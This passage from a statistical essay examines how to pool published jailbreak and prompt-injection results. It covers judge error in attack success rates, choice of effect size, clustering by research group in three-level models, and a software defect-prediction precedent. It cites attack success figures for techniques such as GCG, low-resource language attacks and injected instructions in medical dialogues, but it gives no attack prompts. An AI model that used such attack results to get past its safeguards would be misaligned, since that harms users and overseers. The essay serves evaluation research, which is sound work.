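*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on how often judges err. It compared the verdicts of four automated judges with newly collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five types of attack. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack and the model, and on average was only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample included few plain refusals, which are common and easy to classify. The result therefore applies to difficult responses and is weak evidence of the judges' overall accuracy.

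Wrongly accepted responses also inflate the attack success rate (ASR) more when an attack gets more attempts per prompt. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, an attack with 50 independent attempts per prompt would have an ASR of 39.5% without a single real success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack that samples many responses benefited disproportionately from such errors.

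That paper proposes multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. An ASR of 60% with a precision of 50% would become 30%. This removes false successes but doesn't add back real ones the judge missed. It also requires human labels for each combination of attack and model, and Chouldechova and colleagues say jailbreak papers rarely report how well their judge performs on each model.

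Papers use different judges and even different definitions of success. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jailbreak studies and what each counted as a success. Some counted the absence of a refusal, while others required a direct reply, a harmful one, or a breach of a company's safety policy. No two studies used both the same criterion and the same method of checking it.

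The choice of prompts also affects ASR. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), one attack on Vicuna had an ASR of 58% on newly written prompts and 83% and 81% on prompts from two older collections. Some prompts in circulation aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten "Political Activities" questions among the 160 mentioned above and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two.

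Papers that name the same target model may also have tested different versions of it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that GCG's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models had dropped to about 5% by the time the attack prompts came out, probably because of safety patches. Its earlier rate on GPT-3.5 was 44% to 50%, depending on the source of the prompts.

### Choosing an effect size

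Suppose a meta-analyst finds papers that share a judge and a budget. The next choice is which number to take from each of them.

The raw attack success rate is the easiest to collect, but it can be misleading because it depends on both the strength of the attack and how often the model gives unsafe responses without one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports similar rates under attack for two categories, with the tested models giving unsafe responses to 17.67% of prompts about sexual content and 14.78% of prompts about child sexual exploitation. Without an attack, the rates were 20.31% and 5.21%. The attacks therefore raised the rate by almost ten percentage points for child sexual exploitation and lowered it by nearly three for sexual content.

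Raw ASRs near 0% or 100% also distort the weights. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points for a paper with 49 successes on 50 prompts and 7.1 points for a paper with 25. The common-effect model would give the first paper about 13 times as much weight. A paper with 50 successes would have a standard error of zero and therefore infinite weight.

Subtracting the baseline accounts for the model's prior weakness, but a higher baseline also limits how much an attack can add. In Nguyen and colleagues' results under the keyword rule, the low-resource language attack succeeded on all 50 requests to Vicuna and on 46 of the 50 to Llama 2. The baselines were 30% for Vicuna and zero for Llama 2, so the attack looks weaker on Vicuna, with a gain of 70 percentage points compared with 92 on Llama 2. No attack could have added more than 70 points to Vicuna's baseline.

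The log odds ratio has no such limits. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so an ASR of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If p₀ is the rate without the attack or defence and p₁ is the rate with it, the log odds ratio is

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)].

The next table imagines a defence that cuts the odds of success to a quarter wherever anyone uses it.

| ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Cut in points | Cut as a share of undefended ASR | Log odds ratio |
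|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 82.6% | 12.4 | 13% | −1.39 |
| 80% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 38% | −1.39 |
| 50% | 20.0% | 30.0 | 60% | −1.39 |
| 10% | 2.7% | 7.3 | 73% | −1.39 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 75% | −1.39 |

If each row came from a different paper with unlimited prompts, a meta-analysis of the cuts in points would give a standard deviation of 13 points between the true effects. That is about as large as the τ of 12.7 in the earlier example of twelve papers, but here it comes entirely from the choice of scale, since the log odds ratios are identical. They are identical because the table was built that way. A real defence might instead remove a fixed share of successes, which would make the fourth column the stable one, so data are needed to show which scale varies least.

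Some researchers report robust accuracy, a term from work on image classifiers for the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly under attack. For jailbreaks, the equivalent is the share of attacked prompts that get a safe response, or 100% minus the ASR. In percentage points, the gain in robust accuracy equals the cut in ASR, so it has the same floors and ceilings. The proportional changes can be very different. In the table's first row, the ASR falls by only 13%, but the share of safe responses more than triples, from 5% to 17.4%. One advantage of the log odds ratio is that only its sign changes when the analyst counts safe responses instead of successful attacks.

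The log odds ratio becomes infinite when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and such results are common. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* tested prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model receives. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues, and the same outcome occurred in 4 of 108 control dialogues. The difference is 90.7 percentage points, or a log odds ratio of 6.1 with a standard error of about 0.7 if the two sets of dialogues are treated as unrelated. But for two of the three models, the attack succeeded in all 36 dialogues, so neither has a finite log odds ratio of its own.

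The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to every count. For the low-resource language attack on Llama 2, this gives a log odds ratio of 7.0. Adding 0.1 instead gives 8.6, so the estimate depends heavily on an arbitrary constant.

Log odds ratios also mean little to most readers. A sensible compromise is to pool the log odds ratios and then convert the result to an ASR for a stated baseline. For example, with a pooled value of −1.39, a model with an undefended ASR of 60% would have a defended ASR of 27%.

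### The case for pooling anyway

A random-effects model includes differences in judges, budgets and prompts in τ², but its mean is then an average over whatever procedures researchers happened to use. If next year's papers allow 100 attempts instead of ten, the pooled ASR will rise even if no attack or model has changed.

A better argument is that published ASRs are fairly reproducible once the procedure is fixed. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and reran each one under its paper's own settings as far as possible. The new ASRs were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, with a range from −16 to +20. For comparison, two tests of an attack with a true ASR of 50%, each on a different set of 100 prompts, would differ by an average of 5.6 points by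 chance alone.

The average of 0.26 makes the published results look slightly more reproducible than they are. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, the agents revised it once and kept the new version if it did no worse, but they did not revise attacks that scored too high. Even so, the results suggest that differences in procedure account for more of the disagreement between papers than careless or invented numbers do. An analyst can in principle record procedures and adjust for them.

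A meta-regression with the judge, budget and target model as moderators is one way to adjust for differences between papers. It removes the average effect of each recorded difference.

The judge's effect depends on the attack. Across Nguyen and colleagues' eight attacks, switching from the keyword rule to the language model lowers the ASR by an average of 41.5 points. But the drop is 93.3 points for the low-resource language attack, and the ASR rises slightly for the in-context attack. A single coefficient for the judge would be badly wrong for both of these attacks. A separate coefficient for each pairing of judge and attack would fix this, but estimating them would take far more papers than most topics have.

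Other fields also have too few studies. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation*, a meta-analysis of AI tools for reading dental scans, omitted meta-regression because every analysis had fewer than ten studies in at least one category. An analysis can also use moderators only if papers report them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

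The alternative is to pool only contrasts within papers, such as the same model with and without a defence, tested with the same prompts and judge. By the formula for judge error, if a judge has the same error rates in both conditions, the observed difference is

(TPR − FPR) × (the true difference).

Constant leniency in the judge therefore cancels out of the difference, but the judge's errors still shrink that difference. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, a true reduction of 20 percentage points would be measured as 12.

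Scoring errors don't cancel when the error rates differ between the two conditions. Compared with no attack, the low-resource language attack raises the measured success rate by 83.3 points under the keyword rule and lowers it by 5.3 points under the language model. These effects have opposite signs even though both come from comparisons within one study, on the same models and prompts. Estimates of robustness gains may be more reliable, since the same attack is used with and without the defence, but a defence that changes how a model phrases its responses could also change the error rates.

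Comparisons within a single paper can also have unequal budgets. The comparison of one response with 392 and the comparison of 50 attempts with a single unmodified question were each made within a single paper. An analyst would have to read each paper's methods and discard unequal comparisons, along with papers that report no baseline.

The standard errors are also a problem. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses statistical tests that treat its prompts as unpaired. An analyst who has only such tests and overall percentages must again guess the correlation between the two sets of scores.

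Pooling matched contrasts on the log odds scale, with judge type as a moderator, is probably the best an analyst can do with published numbers, but rerunning the attacks would be better. Fang and colleagues tested their 30 attacks on ten models with one list of prompts and one judge. This removes most differences in procedure but makes all 300 results depend on that judge.

### What researchers have pooled so far

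Published meta-analyses that pool jailbreak, prompt-injection or robustness results with a random-effects model are hard to find, though some may exist. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) describe their review of 78 studies, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, as a meta-analysis, but it gives no pooled estimate or I² and does not model dependence between studies. A survey of jailbreaks by Zhou, Sun and Meng includes a correlation analysis across published attacks, which does not estimate an average effect.

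In *EvalSafetyGap*, the largest relevant review, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) covered 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety but chose not to pool the results. They concluded that the benchmarks, judges and assumptions about attackers differed too much for a pooled estimate to be meaningful. Where a paper gave the details, they recorded each attack result with its target model, judge, attempt budget and the attacker's level of access, which are the moderators a meta-regression would need. However, their review spans eight areas of research, from benchmark design to governance, so their decision doesn't rule out pooling a narrower set of papers, such as tests of one defence with similar judges.

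A neighbouring topic, the persuasiveness of language models, does have pooled estimates. They use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 effects and found a g of 0.020, or practically nothing. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for meta-analysis, pooled 20 effects on the same question and found 0.143, which is small but about seven times as large. When its researchers left out each study in turn, the estimate stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16, so it did not depend on any single study. That check would not detect an estimate that depends on several studies from the same research group.

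## What does clustering by research group do to a pooled result?

Leaving out one research group at a time, instead of one paper, would show whether a pooled result depends on any single group, but it would not correct the standard error. The random-effects model needs a term for the group to do that.

### A model with groups in it

The three-level model is

y_ij = μ + g_j + u_ij + e_ij.

Here y_ij is the result of paper i from group j, and μ is the overall average. The group effect, g_j, is how far the group's average true effect lies from μ, and every paper from the group shares it. The remaining terms belong to the single paper: u_ij is the difference between its true effect and its group's average, and e_ij is its sampling error. The between-group variance, τ_B², is the variance of g_j, and the within-group variance, τ_W², is the variance of u_ij. Together they make up the total heterogeneity,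 τ². (Symbols differ between sources, and some give τ² to the between-group part alone.)

The ten points that a lenient in-house judge adds to all of a group's ASRs are part of g_j. If the group tests a different target model in each paper, the differences between models are part of u_ij.

Two papers from the same group have g_j in common and nothing else, so their covariance is τ_B². Dividing by the total variance of a result gives the within-group correlation:

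ρ = τ_B²/(τ_B² + τ_W² + SE²)

Haghnejad and Farahati call this pattern hierarchical dependence.

Some meta-analyses of machine learning already use a three-level model, but with the paper as the cluster. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025), which covers sentiment analysis, allows results within a paper to be correlated and assumes that different papers are independent. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) does the same. This model doesn't account for correlation between papers from the same research group. If each paper contributes one result, the model can't separate the variance within papers from the variance between them, and if papers contribute several, the analyst needs a fourth level for the group.

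### How many independent papers is a set of papers worth?

Suppose J groups each publish m papers, all with the same standard error. Averaging a group's papers reduces the part of the variance that comes from u_ij and e_ij, but g_j is the same in every paper and survives intact. The variance of a group's mean is therefore τ_B² + (τ_W² + SE²)/m. The groups are independent, so the variance of the average across all of them is

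Var(μ̂) = τ_B²/J + (τ_W² + SE²)/(Jm).

To compare this with the ordinary formula, write σ² for the total variance of one result. Then τ_B² is ρσ², τ_W² + SE² is (1 − ρ)σ², and the expression becomes

Var(μ̂) = (σ²/Jm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that Jm independent papers would give. The second is the inflation factor, which includes m − 1 because each paper can be correlated with the m − 1 others from its group. Survey statisticians call the inflation factor the design effect, and economists call it the Moulton factor, after a 1986 paper by Moulton.

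If five research groups each contribute four papers, with a between-group variance of 100, a within-group variance of 50 and a sampling variance of 25, the variance of the pooled mean is 100/5 + 75/20, or 23.75. If the same total variance of 175 were independent across the 20 papers, the variance of the mean would be 175/20, or 8.75. Clustering therefore inflates the variance by a factor of 23.75/8.75, or 2.71. This factor can also be calculated from the within-group correlation, which is 100/175, or 0.57, as 1 + 3 × 0.57. The effective number of papers is 20/2.71, or 7.4, which means the 20 papers estimate the average about as precisely as 7.4 independent papers would.

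The same variances give very different precision when the papers are spread differently across groups.

| Groups × papers in each | Total papers | Variance of the mean | Standard error (points) | Inflation factor | Effective number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 | 20 | 8.75 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| 10 × 2 | 20 | 13.75 | 3.7 | 1.57 | 12.7 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 23.75 | 4.9 | 2.71 | 7.4 |
| 2 × 10 | 20 | 53.75 | 7.3 | 6.14 | 3.3 |
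| 5 × 20 | 100 | 20.75 | 4.6 | 11.86 | 8.4 |

The estimate in the last row uses five times as many papers as the one in the third row but is hardly more precise. The variance can't fall below 100/5 however many papers the five groups write, so their papers can never provide more information than 5/0.57, or 8.75, independent papers. Adding one paper from each of four new groups would improve the estimate's precision more than adding 80 papers from the original five.

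Even a weak correlation matters if groups are large. With a correlation of 0.05 and 21 papers per group, the inflation factor is 2, and the true standard error is 41% larger than the ordinary formula gives. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, makes the same point about regressions, where a cluster may contain thousands of observations and a barely detectable correlation can produce large errors. Literatures on a single jailbreak defence are far smaller, so the correlation has to be substantial to change the standard error much.

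When groups differ in size, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives the standard replacement for m as Σm_j²/Σm_j, where m_j is the number of papers from group j. This is the size of a paper's group, averaged over papers. It exceeds the average group size because larger groups contribute more papers.

The effective number of papers depends on the question as well as the papers. In one of Noonan's examples, 1,000 clustered rows carried as much information as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. For some questions, clustering even makes the estimate more precise. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) works through a regression with 40 clusters of ten observations and a within-cluster correlation of 0.77. The variance of the coefficient is 7.94 times what independent data would give if the variable is constant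 within each cluster, and 0.23 times if the variable differs only within clusters.

In a meta-regression of jailbreak papers, a group's in-house judge is the same across its papers, but the target model could vary within a group. Suppose each of ten groups publishes two papers, one on an older model and one on a newer one. Subtracting one result from the other within each group cancels the group effect. With the variances above, the average difference between the models has a variance of 15, compared with 35 if all 20 papers came from different groups. An analyst who inflated every standard error by the same factor to account for clustering would therefore increase this one when it should be reduced.

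### Why the ordinary τ² comes out too low

An analyst who ignores the groups in the five-by-four example will usually not report even the 8.75. The ordinary method estimates τ² from how much the papers' results vary, and results from one group vary less than independent results would.

Pairs of papers make the size of the error easy to work out. The sample variance is half the average squared difference between two papers, taken over all pairs. Twenty papers form 190 pairs, and in 30 of those both papers come from the same group. Such a pair has the same g_j on both sides, so its difference contains none of the between-group variance. The estimate therefore misses 30/190 of 100, which is 15.8, and averages 134 when the total heterogeneity is 150. In general, the shortfall is

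τ_B²(m − 1)/(Jm − 1).

The reported variance of the mean then averages (134 + 25)/20, or about 8.0, so the reported standard error is roughly 2.8 points, while the true one is 4.9. A 95% confidence interval built this way would contain the true average only about three-quarters of the time. Most of the understatement comes from treating the 20 papers as independent, and the low τ² adds a little.

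*Consequences of Misspecifying Levels of Variance in Cross-Classified Longitudinal Data Structures* reports a similar result for multilevel models in general. It found that when simulated data have three levels and the analyst omits the top one, its variance is added to the middle level. In a pooled analysis that ignores research groups, most of the variance between groups is counted as variance between papers. The analysis can therefore describe the disagreement between papers fairly well but give a badly wrong estimate of the mean's precision.

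### The twelve papers again

The earlier example had twelve papers on one defence, with cuts in ASR of 38, 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 5, 15, 20, 25, 25 and 30 points, each with a standard error of 5. If the first six papers come from one research group and the other six from six different groups, the analysis changes a good deal, even though the results are the same.

| | Twelve independent papers | Seven groups |
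|---|---|---|
| Mean cut (points) | 31.5 | 23.7 |
| Standard error (points) | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.8 to 40.2 | 12.4 to 35.0 |
| Heterogeneity | τ² = 162 | τ_B² = 127, τ_W² = 0 |
| 95% prediction interval | 1.8 to 61.2 (new paper) | −7.6 to 55.1 (new group) |

The analyst first estimates the within-group variance, which only the large group's results can inform. Those six results have a sample variance of 14. Sampling error alone should produce a variance of about 25, so the estimate of within-group variance is negative and the analyst sets it to zero. The analyst can then replace the six results with their mean, 43 points, which has a sampling variance of 25/6, or about 4.2.

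That leaves seven results to pool, one for each group, with the large group's result being 43. The Paule–Mandel method picks the between-group variance at which Q, computed with random-effects weights, equals its degrees of freedom. Here there are 6 degrees of freedom, and the variance is about 127. REML gives a variance of 134 and the same mean to one decimal place, so the choice of estimator doesn't explain the change.

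The pooled estimate falls from 31.5 points in the first analysis to 23.7 in the second because the large group has less weight. Its papers average 43 points, and the others average 20. In the first analysis, the twelve papers had equal weight, so the large group had half. In the second, the large group has 16% of the weight and each of the other groups has 14%. The large group still has slightly more weight than each of the others because its mean has less sampling error, but the difference in sampling variance is small compared with the between-group variance of 127.

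The **standard error** rises only from 3.9 to 4.6, even though the papers are heavily clustered, because the new weights account for the clustering. If the analyst had kept the plain average of 31.5 and corrected only its standard error, it would have been 6.3. A typical paper belongs to a group of 3.5, and the within-group correlation is 127/152, or 0.84, so Noonan's formula gives an inflation factor of 3.1. The plain average therefore has the precision of 3.9 independent papers, while the reweighted mean has the precision of about 7.2.

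The confidence interval also widens because its multiplier rises from 2.20 to 2.45. The multiplier now comes from a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of groups. Kulinskaya and Hoaglin (2024) tested the choice of distribution on simulated data in *Simulations for estimation of random effects and overall effect in three-level meta-analysis*. With five clusters, 95% intervals that used the normal multiplier of 1.96 often contained the true mean less than 90% of the time, while those that used the t distribution came close to 95%. Their clusters were all the same size, but the groups here differ in size.

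The heterogeneity estimate, τ², falls from 162 with twelve separate results to 127 with seven groups, even though the ordinary analysis underestimates τ² on average. If the true between-group variance were 127, with no within-group variance, the ordinary analysis of groups of these sizes would give about 98 on average. It gives more here because the group with half the papers also happens to have the most favourable results. The twelve results therefore split into two distant halves, which inflates their scatter, whereas the seven-group analysis counts the high result only once.

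Seven groups are too few to estimate the between-group standard deviation well. Its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 26 points, a little wider than the interval of 8 to 23 for τ in the ordinary analysis.

If the thirteenth team from the earlier example is a new group, its true effect has a 95% prediction interval from −7.6 to 55.1 points, so the defence might conceivably make the team's model easier to attack. The interval moves down by nearly 8 points because the mean does. Its width hardly changes, because the smaller variance offsets a larger multiplier (2.57, from a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom).

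For a developer who needs a cut of at least 20 points, the change matters more than the endpoints suggest. The chance of falling short rises from almost 20% under the earlier assumptions to about 37%.

But if the new paper comes from the large group, the best guess is about 42 points, close to that group's own average. The ordinary model gives the same prediction for every new paper, whichever group it comes from.

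The mean would still drop if the within-group variance were well above its estimate of zero. Six papers are too few to rule out quite large differences within groups, and the 95% interval for that variance runs from 0 to 59. If it were 59, the between-group variance would be about 96 and the mean would be 24.9, with a confidence interval of 13.0 to 36.8.

The low scatter within the large group could also arise because the group reused its prompts. Its papers would then share part of their sampling error, and their results would agree more closely than their standard errors imply. The three-level model assumes that sampling errors are independent, but it can absorb the shared part into g_j. Haghnejad and Farahati cite simulations of several outcomes from one study in which a three-level model gave appropriate standard errors despite correlated sampling errors. However, when g_j absorbs shared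 sampling error, the between-group variance no longer measures only differences in true effects.

### When the groups make little difference

Clustering need not change all four quantities, and an analyst who sees one of them hold steady can't assume that the others are safe.

Adjusting for clustering does not change the pooled estimate if every group has the same number of papers and all the papers are equally precise, because the estimate is the plain average with or without the adjustment. In the five-by-four example, the ordinary mean was therefore correct, but its standard error was much too small. If groups differ in size, the estimate usually changes, but in no particular direction unless group size is related to results.

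The pooled average may not move far even when the studies' weights change a lot. Pustejovsky (2020), in *Weighting in multivariate meta-analysis*, analyses 171 estimates from 39 studies, with between one and 18 from each. A model with separate variances between and within studies gives an average effect of 0.226. Leaving out the within-study variance changes some studies' weights a great deal but only lowers the average to 0.224. The average for the twelve jailbreak papers moved more because one group produced half the papers and had unusual results.

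The standard error stays the same if the within-group correlation is zero or each group has only one paper. It changes little if groups are small and the correlation is modest. With two papers per group and a correlation of 0.2, the inflation factor is 1.2, so the standard error should be 10% larger, which would change few decisions.

The ordinary τ² is nearly right when there are many groups and none dominates, because few pairs of papers then come from the same group. With 50 groups of four and the same variances as before, it averages 148.5 when the true value is 150. Having many groups does not correct the standard error, however. The inflation factor depends on the size of the groups, not their number, so it is still 2.71.

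The prediction interval for a new group is less sensitive to clustering than the confidence interval, because it depends mostly on the total heterogeneity. In the five-by-four example, the square root in its formula rises from 11.9 to 13.2 points, or 11%, while the standard error of the mean rises by 73%. But the multiplier should also reflect the number of groups, and with only five, the degrees of freedom fall from 18 to 3, which raises the multiplier from 2.10 to 3.18. With 50 groups, the changes in the square root and the multiplier would both be negligible.

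Counting how many papers each group contributed is a useful step before fitting any model. In the address *Statistical methodology for social science meta-analysis*, Pustejovsky (2026) warned against the naive use of complex models and recommended first describing the dependence in a data set. For the twelve papers, a count would show that one group contributed half of them and that any estimate of the within-group variance depends on that group alone.

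### One vote per group or one per paper?

The weights in the three-level model lie between two simple rules: give every paper the same weight, or give every group the same weight. Pustejovsky derives them exactly for results that are equally precise within a cluster. If sampling errors are independent, each paper in a group of m gets the weight

1/(mτ_B² + τ_W² + SE²).

When the between-group variance is zero, a paper's weight doesn't depend on m, the number of papers from its group. As that variance grows, each paper's weight becomes nearly proportional to 1/m, and the group's total weight approaches that of a group with only one paper. Within-group variance has the opposite effect, because when a group's papers differ from one another, each adds information.

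For the twelve papers, the pooled cut depends only on the within-group correlation.

| Within-group correlation | Weight of the six-paper group, relative to a one-paper group | Share of all weight | Pooled cut (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 50% | 31.5 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 40% | 29.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 31% | 27.1 |
| 0.50 | 1.7 | 22% | 25.1 |
| 0.84 (estimated) | 1.2 | 16% | 23.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 14% | 23.3 |

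More than half of the total change happens by the time the correlation reaches 0.25. An analyst who finds 0.84 implausibly high but accepts that the group's papers are related should still expect a mean well below 31.5.

Averaging each group's results and then pooling the averages comes close to the last row. Pustejovsky and Chen (2024), in *Equivalencies Between Ad Hoc Strategies and Multivariate Models for Meta-Analysis*, show that simple shortcuts like this correspond to particular multivariate models. However, averaging makes it impossible to study differences between papers from the same group, such as those due to the target model.

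Software can determine the choice without the analyst noticing. Fisher and Tipton (2015) describe *robumeta*, a package that computes standard errors that allow for clustering and offers two sets of approximate weights. The set for hierarchical dependence, the kind that research groups cause, gives each paper the weight 1/(τ_B² + τ_W² + SE²). The formula doesn't include the group's size, so the twelve papers would still pool to 31.5. The other set, meant for several measurements of the same subjects, divides by the number of results in the cluster and would give 23.3.

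Fisher and Tipton treat the choice of weights as a matter of efficiency, since the standard errors are valid with any weights if there are enough clusters. The difference in efficiency is considerable here, with an estimated variance of the mean of 39 under the first set of weights and 21 under the second. The choice also moves the estimate by eight points, which matters to a reader.

If a group's size is unrelated to its results, both rules estimate the same μ, so the choice between them affects only efficiency and the analyst should prefer the more precise one. But size and results could easily be related in AI safety. A group that gets good results from a defence has a reason to keep publishing on it, and a group that invented the defence may know the settings in which it works best.

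Suppose half of the groups write one paper each and find a true cut of 20 points, while the other half write six papers each and find 43. The average over groups is 31.5 points, and the average over papers is 39.7. More data would not close this gap, because the two averages describe different populations, a problem that Noonan raises for clustered data in general. The three-level estimate would fall between them, at a point set by the variances, so it would describe neither population exactly.

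The average over papers is the true effect to expect from a paper picked at random from the published literature. It suits a historian of the field, or a reader who wants to know what the typical paper reports. It also gives more weight to groups that publish more, so a group could double its influence by splitting each paper in two.

The average over groups is the result to expect from a group picked at random. It is usually the more relevant average for a developer who plans to use the defence, because the developer is in effect a new group with its own code, models and judge. But if the large group had tested six current models while the other six groups all tested the same obsolete one, the large group's results would be more relevant to a developer with a current model. Weighting groups equally would then give most of the weight to the least relevant evidence. The remedy is to make the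 target model a moderator, because neither weighting rule accounts for relevance.

A meta-analyst who can't choose between the two averages can report both, each with a standard error that allows for clustering: 31.5 points (6.3) over papers and 23.3 points (4.6) over groups. The standard error understates the uncertainty in the average over papers. The large group accounts for 84% of that average's variance, so the average depends mainly on one group's results. Its effective number of clusters is only 1.4, although there are seven groups, according to a formula that *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) takes from earlier work by Carter, Schnepel and Steigerwald.

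## How much do results depend on which group did the work?

For the twelve invented papers, the pooled cut in attack success rate (ASR) ranges from 31.5 to 23.3 points, depending on the within-group correlation. Twelve papers are too few to estimate that correlation well, so an analyst would want evidence from elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for jailbreak papers or any other language-model evaluations. The closest precedent in machine learning is over a decade old and comes from research on software bugs.

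### The dispute over defect prediction

Software developers want to know which parts of a program are likely to contain defects, so they can test those parts first. Researchers train classifiers to predict this from measurements of the code, such as its size, its complexity or how often it has changed. By the end of 2010 they had published more than 200 studies without agreeing on which type of classifier worked best.

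In *Researcher Bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) pooled 600 results from 42 of these studies to find out why the results varied. They converted every result to the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The average was 0.31, but results ranged from −0.50 to 0.99.

They then recorded four features of each result: the type of classifier, the data set, the type of code measurements (metrics) and the research group. They grouped the papers by linking any that shared an author. If A and B wrote one paper and B and C wrote another, all three belonged to the same group. The 42 papers fell into 23 groups.

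An analysis of variance divides the total variation between results into shares for each feature. Shepperd and colleagues ran it for each feature alone and then for all four together.

| Feature | Share of variance, alone | Share of variance, joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Data set | 31.0% | 11.2% |
| Metrics | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| Classifier | 8.2% | 1.3% |

Most of the studies set out to compare classifiers, but the choice of classifier explained almost none of the variation in results in the joint model. Shepperd and colleagues concluded that "it matters more who does the work than what is done." They suspected that groups differed in expertise, and that researchers who knew which method they were testing had unintentionally favoured some results.

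The first column of the table suggests a different reading, because groups tended to use particular data sets. Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, reanalysed the same data and found that the effects of group and data set are hard to separate. Thirteen of the 23 groups had used only one family of data sets. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the association was 0.56 between group and data set and 0.65 between group and metrics.

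When two features overlap like this, this type of analysis of variance assigns the shared part to whichever feature the analyst enters first. Shepperd and colleagues entered group first because on its own it explained 0.01 percentage points more of the variance than data set did. Group and data set together account for 42.2% of the variance. If they had entered data set first, it would have been assigned 31.0% and group only 11.2%, so about 20 percentage points of the variance could be assigned to either.

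To get around the overlap, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues looked only at the 126 results, from seven groups, that used the Eclipse family of software data sets. A model with metrics and classifier fitted these results better than one with group and classifier. They concluded that the apparent effect of the group mostly reflects researchers' habit of reusing the same data and metrics.

In *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017) objected that this discarded 79% of the results. They ran the same kind of analysis on a larger family of NASA data sets and compared the results with those for Eclipse.

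| | Eclipse | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 126 | 351 |
| Groups | 7 | 14 |
| Share of variance: group | 3.6% | 21.2% |
| Share of variance: metrics | 17.8% | Same for all results |
| Share of variance: classifier | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The Eclipse figure is no evidence of a group effect, although the reply calls it highly significant. Even if all seven groups had the same true performance, differences between them would account for about 5% of the variance in 126 results by chance. The NASA figure is much harder to dismiss, since chance would produce only about 4%. All the NASA results used the same type of metrics, so metrics can't explain the figure. Differences in data sets might still explain part of it, because a family can contain several data sets and groups may have picked different ones.

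### What the dispute settles

The exchange leaves little doubt that results from the same group resembled each other, at least in the full data and in the NASA subset, but it doesn't establish why. Shepperd and colleagues concede that research group is probably a proxy for other factors, such as expertise and preferred methods of analysis.

For a pooled standard error, why a group's results resemble each other matters less than how much they do. Given the number and sizes of the groups, a 31.0% share corresponds to a within-group correlation of about 0.30. Some groups reported more than 70 results, so the inflation factor for the plain average is about 15, and the 600 results estimate the average about as precisely as 41 independent ones would. If the variation that group and data set both explain is attributed to the data set, the correlation due to the group alone is closer to 0.1. But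 results that resemble each other because a group reused its data are still not independent, and data sets used by several groups also add correlation between groups.

The reason results depend on the research group matters to an analyst who wants to remove that dependence. The analyst can record data sets and metrics and adjust for them in a meta-regression, but expertise and unintentional bias are much harder to record.

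A more serious problem with borrowing the figure of 0.30 is that it doesn't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the paper. Fifteen of the 23 groups contributed a single paper, and those papers supplied 233 of the 600 results. Differences between those groups can't be distinguished from differences between their papers. Results from one paper have far more in common than results from two papers by the same team, because they usually share code, data preparation and a date. A model with separate levels for paper and group could have separated the two effects, but Shepperd and colleagues didn't include a level for the paper. A meta-analyst who takes one result from each jailbreak paper needs the correlation between different papers from the same group, which is probably lower than 0.30.

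Their joint model also includes an interaction between group and classifier, which accounts for 6.6% of the variance. The interaction means that a classifier did better when some groups used it than when others did. One explanation, which Shepperd and colleagues take from a 1990s book, is that researchers have a "pet" algorithm they know how to use well.

The advice to pool contrasts within papers, such as a model with and without a defence, does not fully deal with this interaction. Such a contrast removes a group's constant leniency, but not the effect of its skill with its own method. In the defect-prediction data, the interaction (6.6%) was five times as large as the classifier's own share (1.3%), so the advantage of one classifier over another depended more on the group than on the classifiers. Similarly, part of the robustness gain that a defence's inventors report may come from how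 well they know the defence.

### Groups from a co-author network

Shepperd and colleagues used the simplest possible rule to define their groups. Moulin and Amaral, two biomedical researchers, published a more refined five-step method in 2020 and applied it to four existing meta-analyses.

1. Draw a network in which each point is an author, and connect two authors if they wrote a paper together. The more results in the meta-analysis the two share, the stronger the link.
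2. Divide the network into communities with the Louvain method. This looks for a division with high modularity, meaning that the share of links inside communities is well above what would be expected if the same authors had linked up at random. It starts with each author alone and moves authors into a neighbour's community whenever that raises modularity. It then treats each community as a single point and repeats the process.
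3. Assign each paper to the community that most of its authors belong to.
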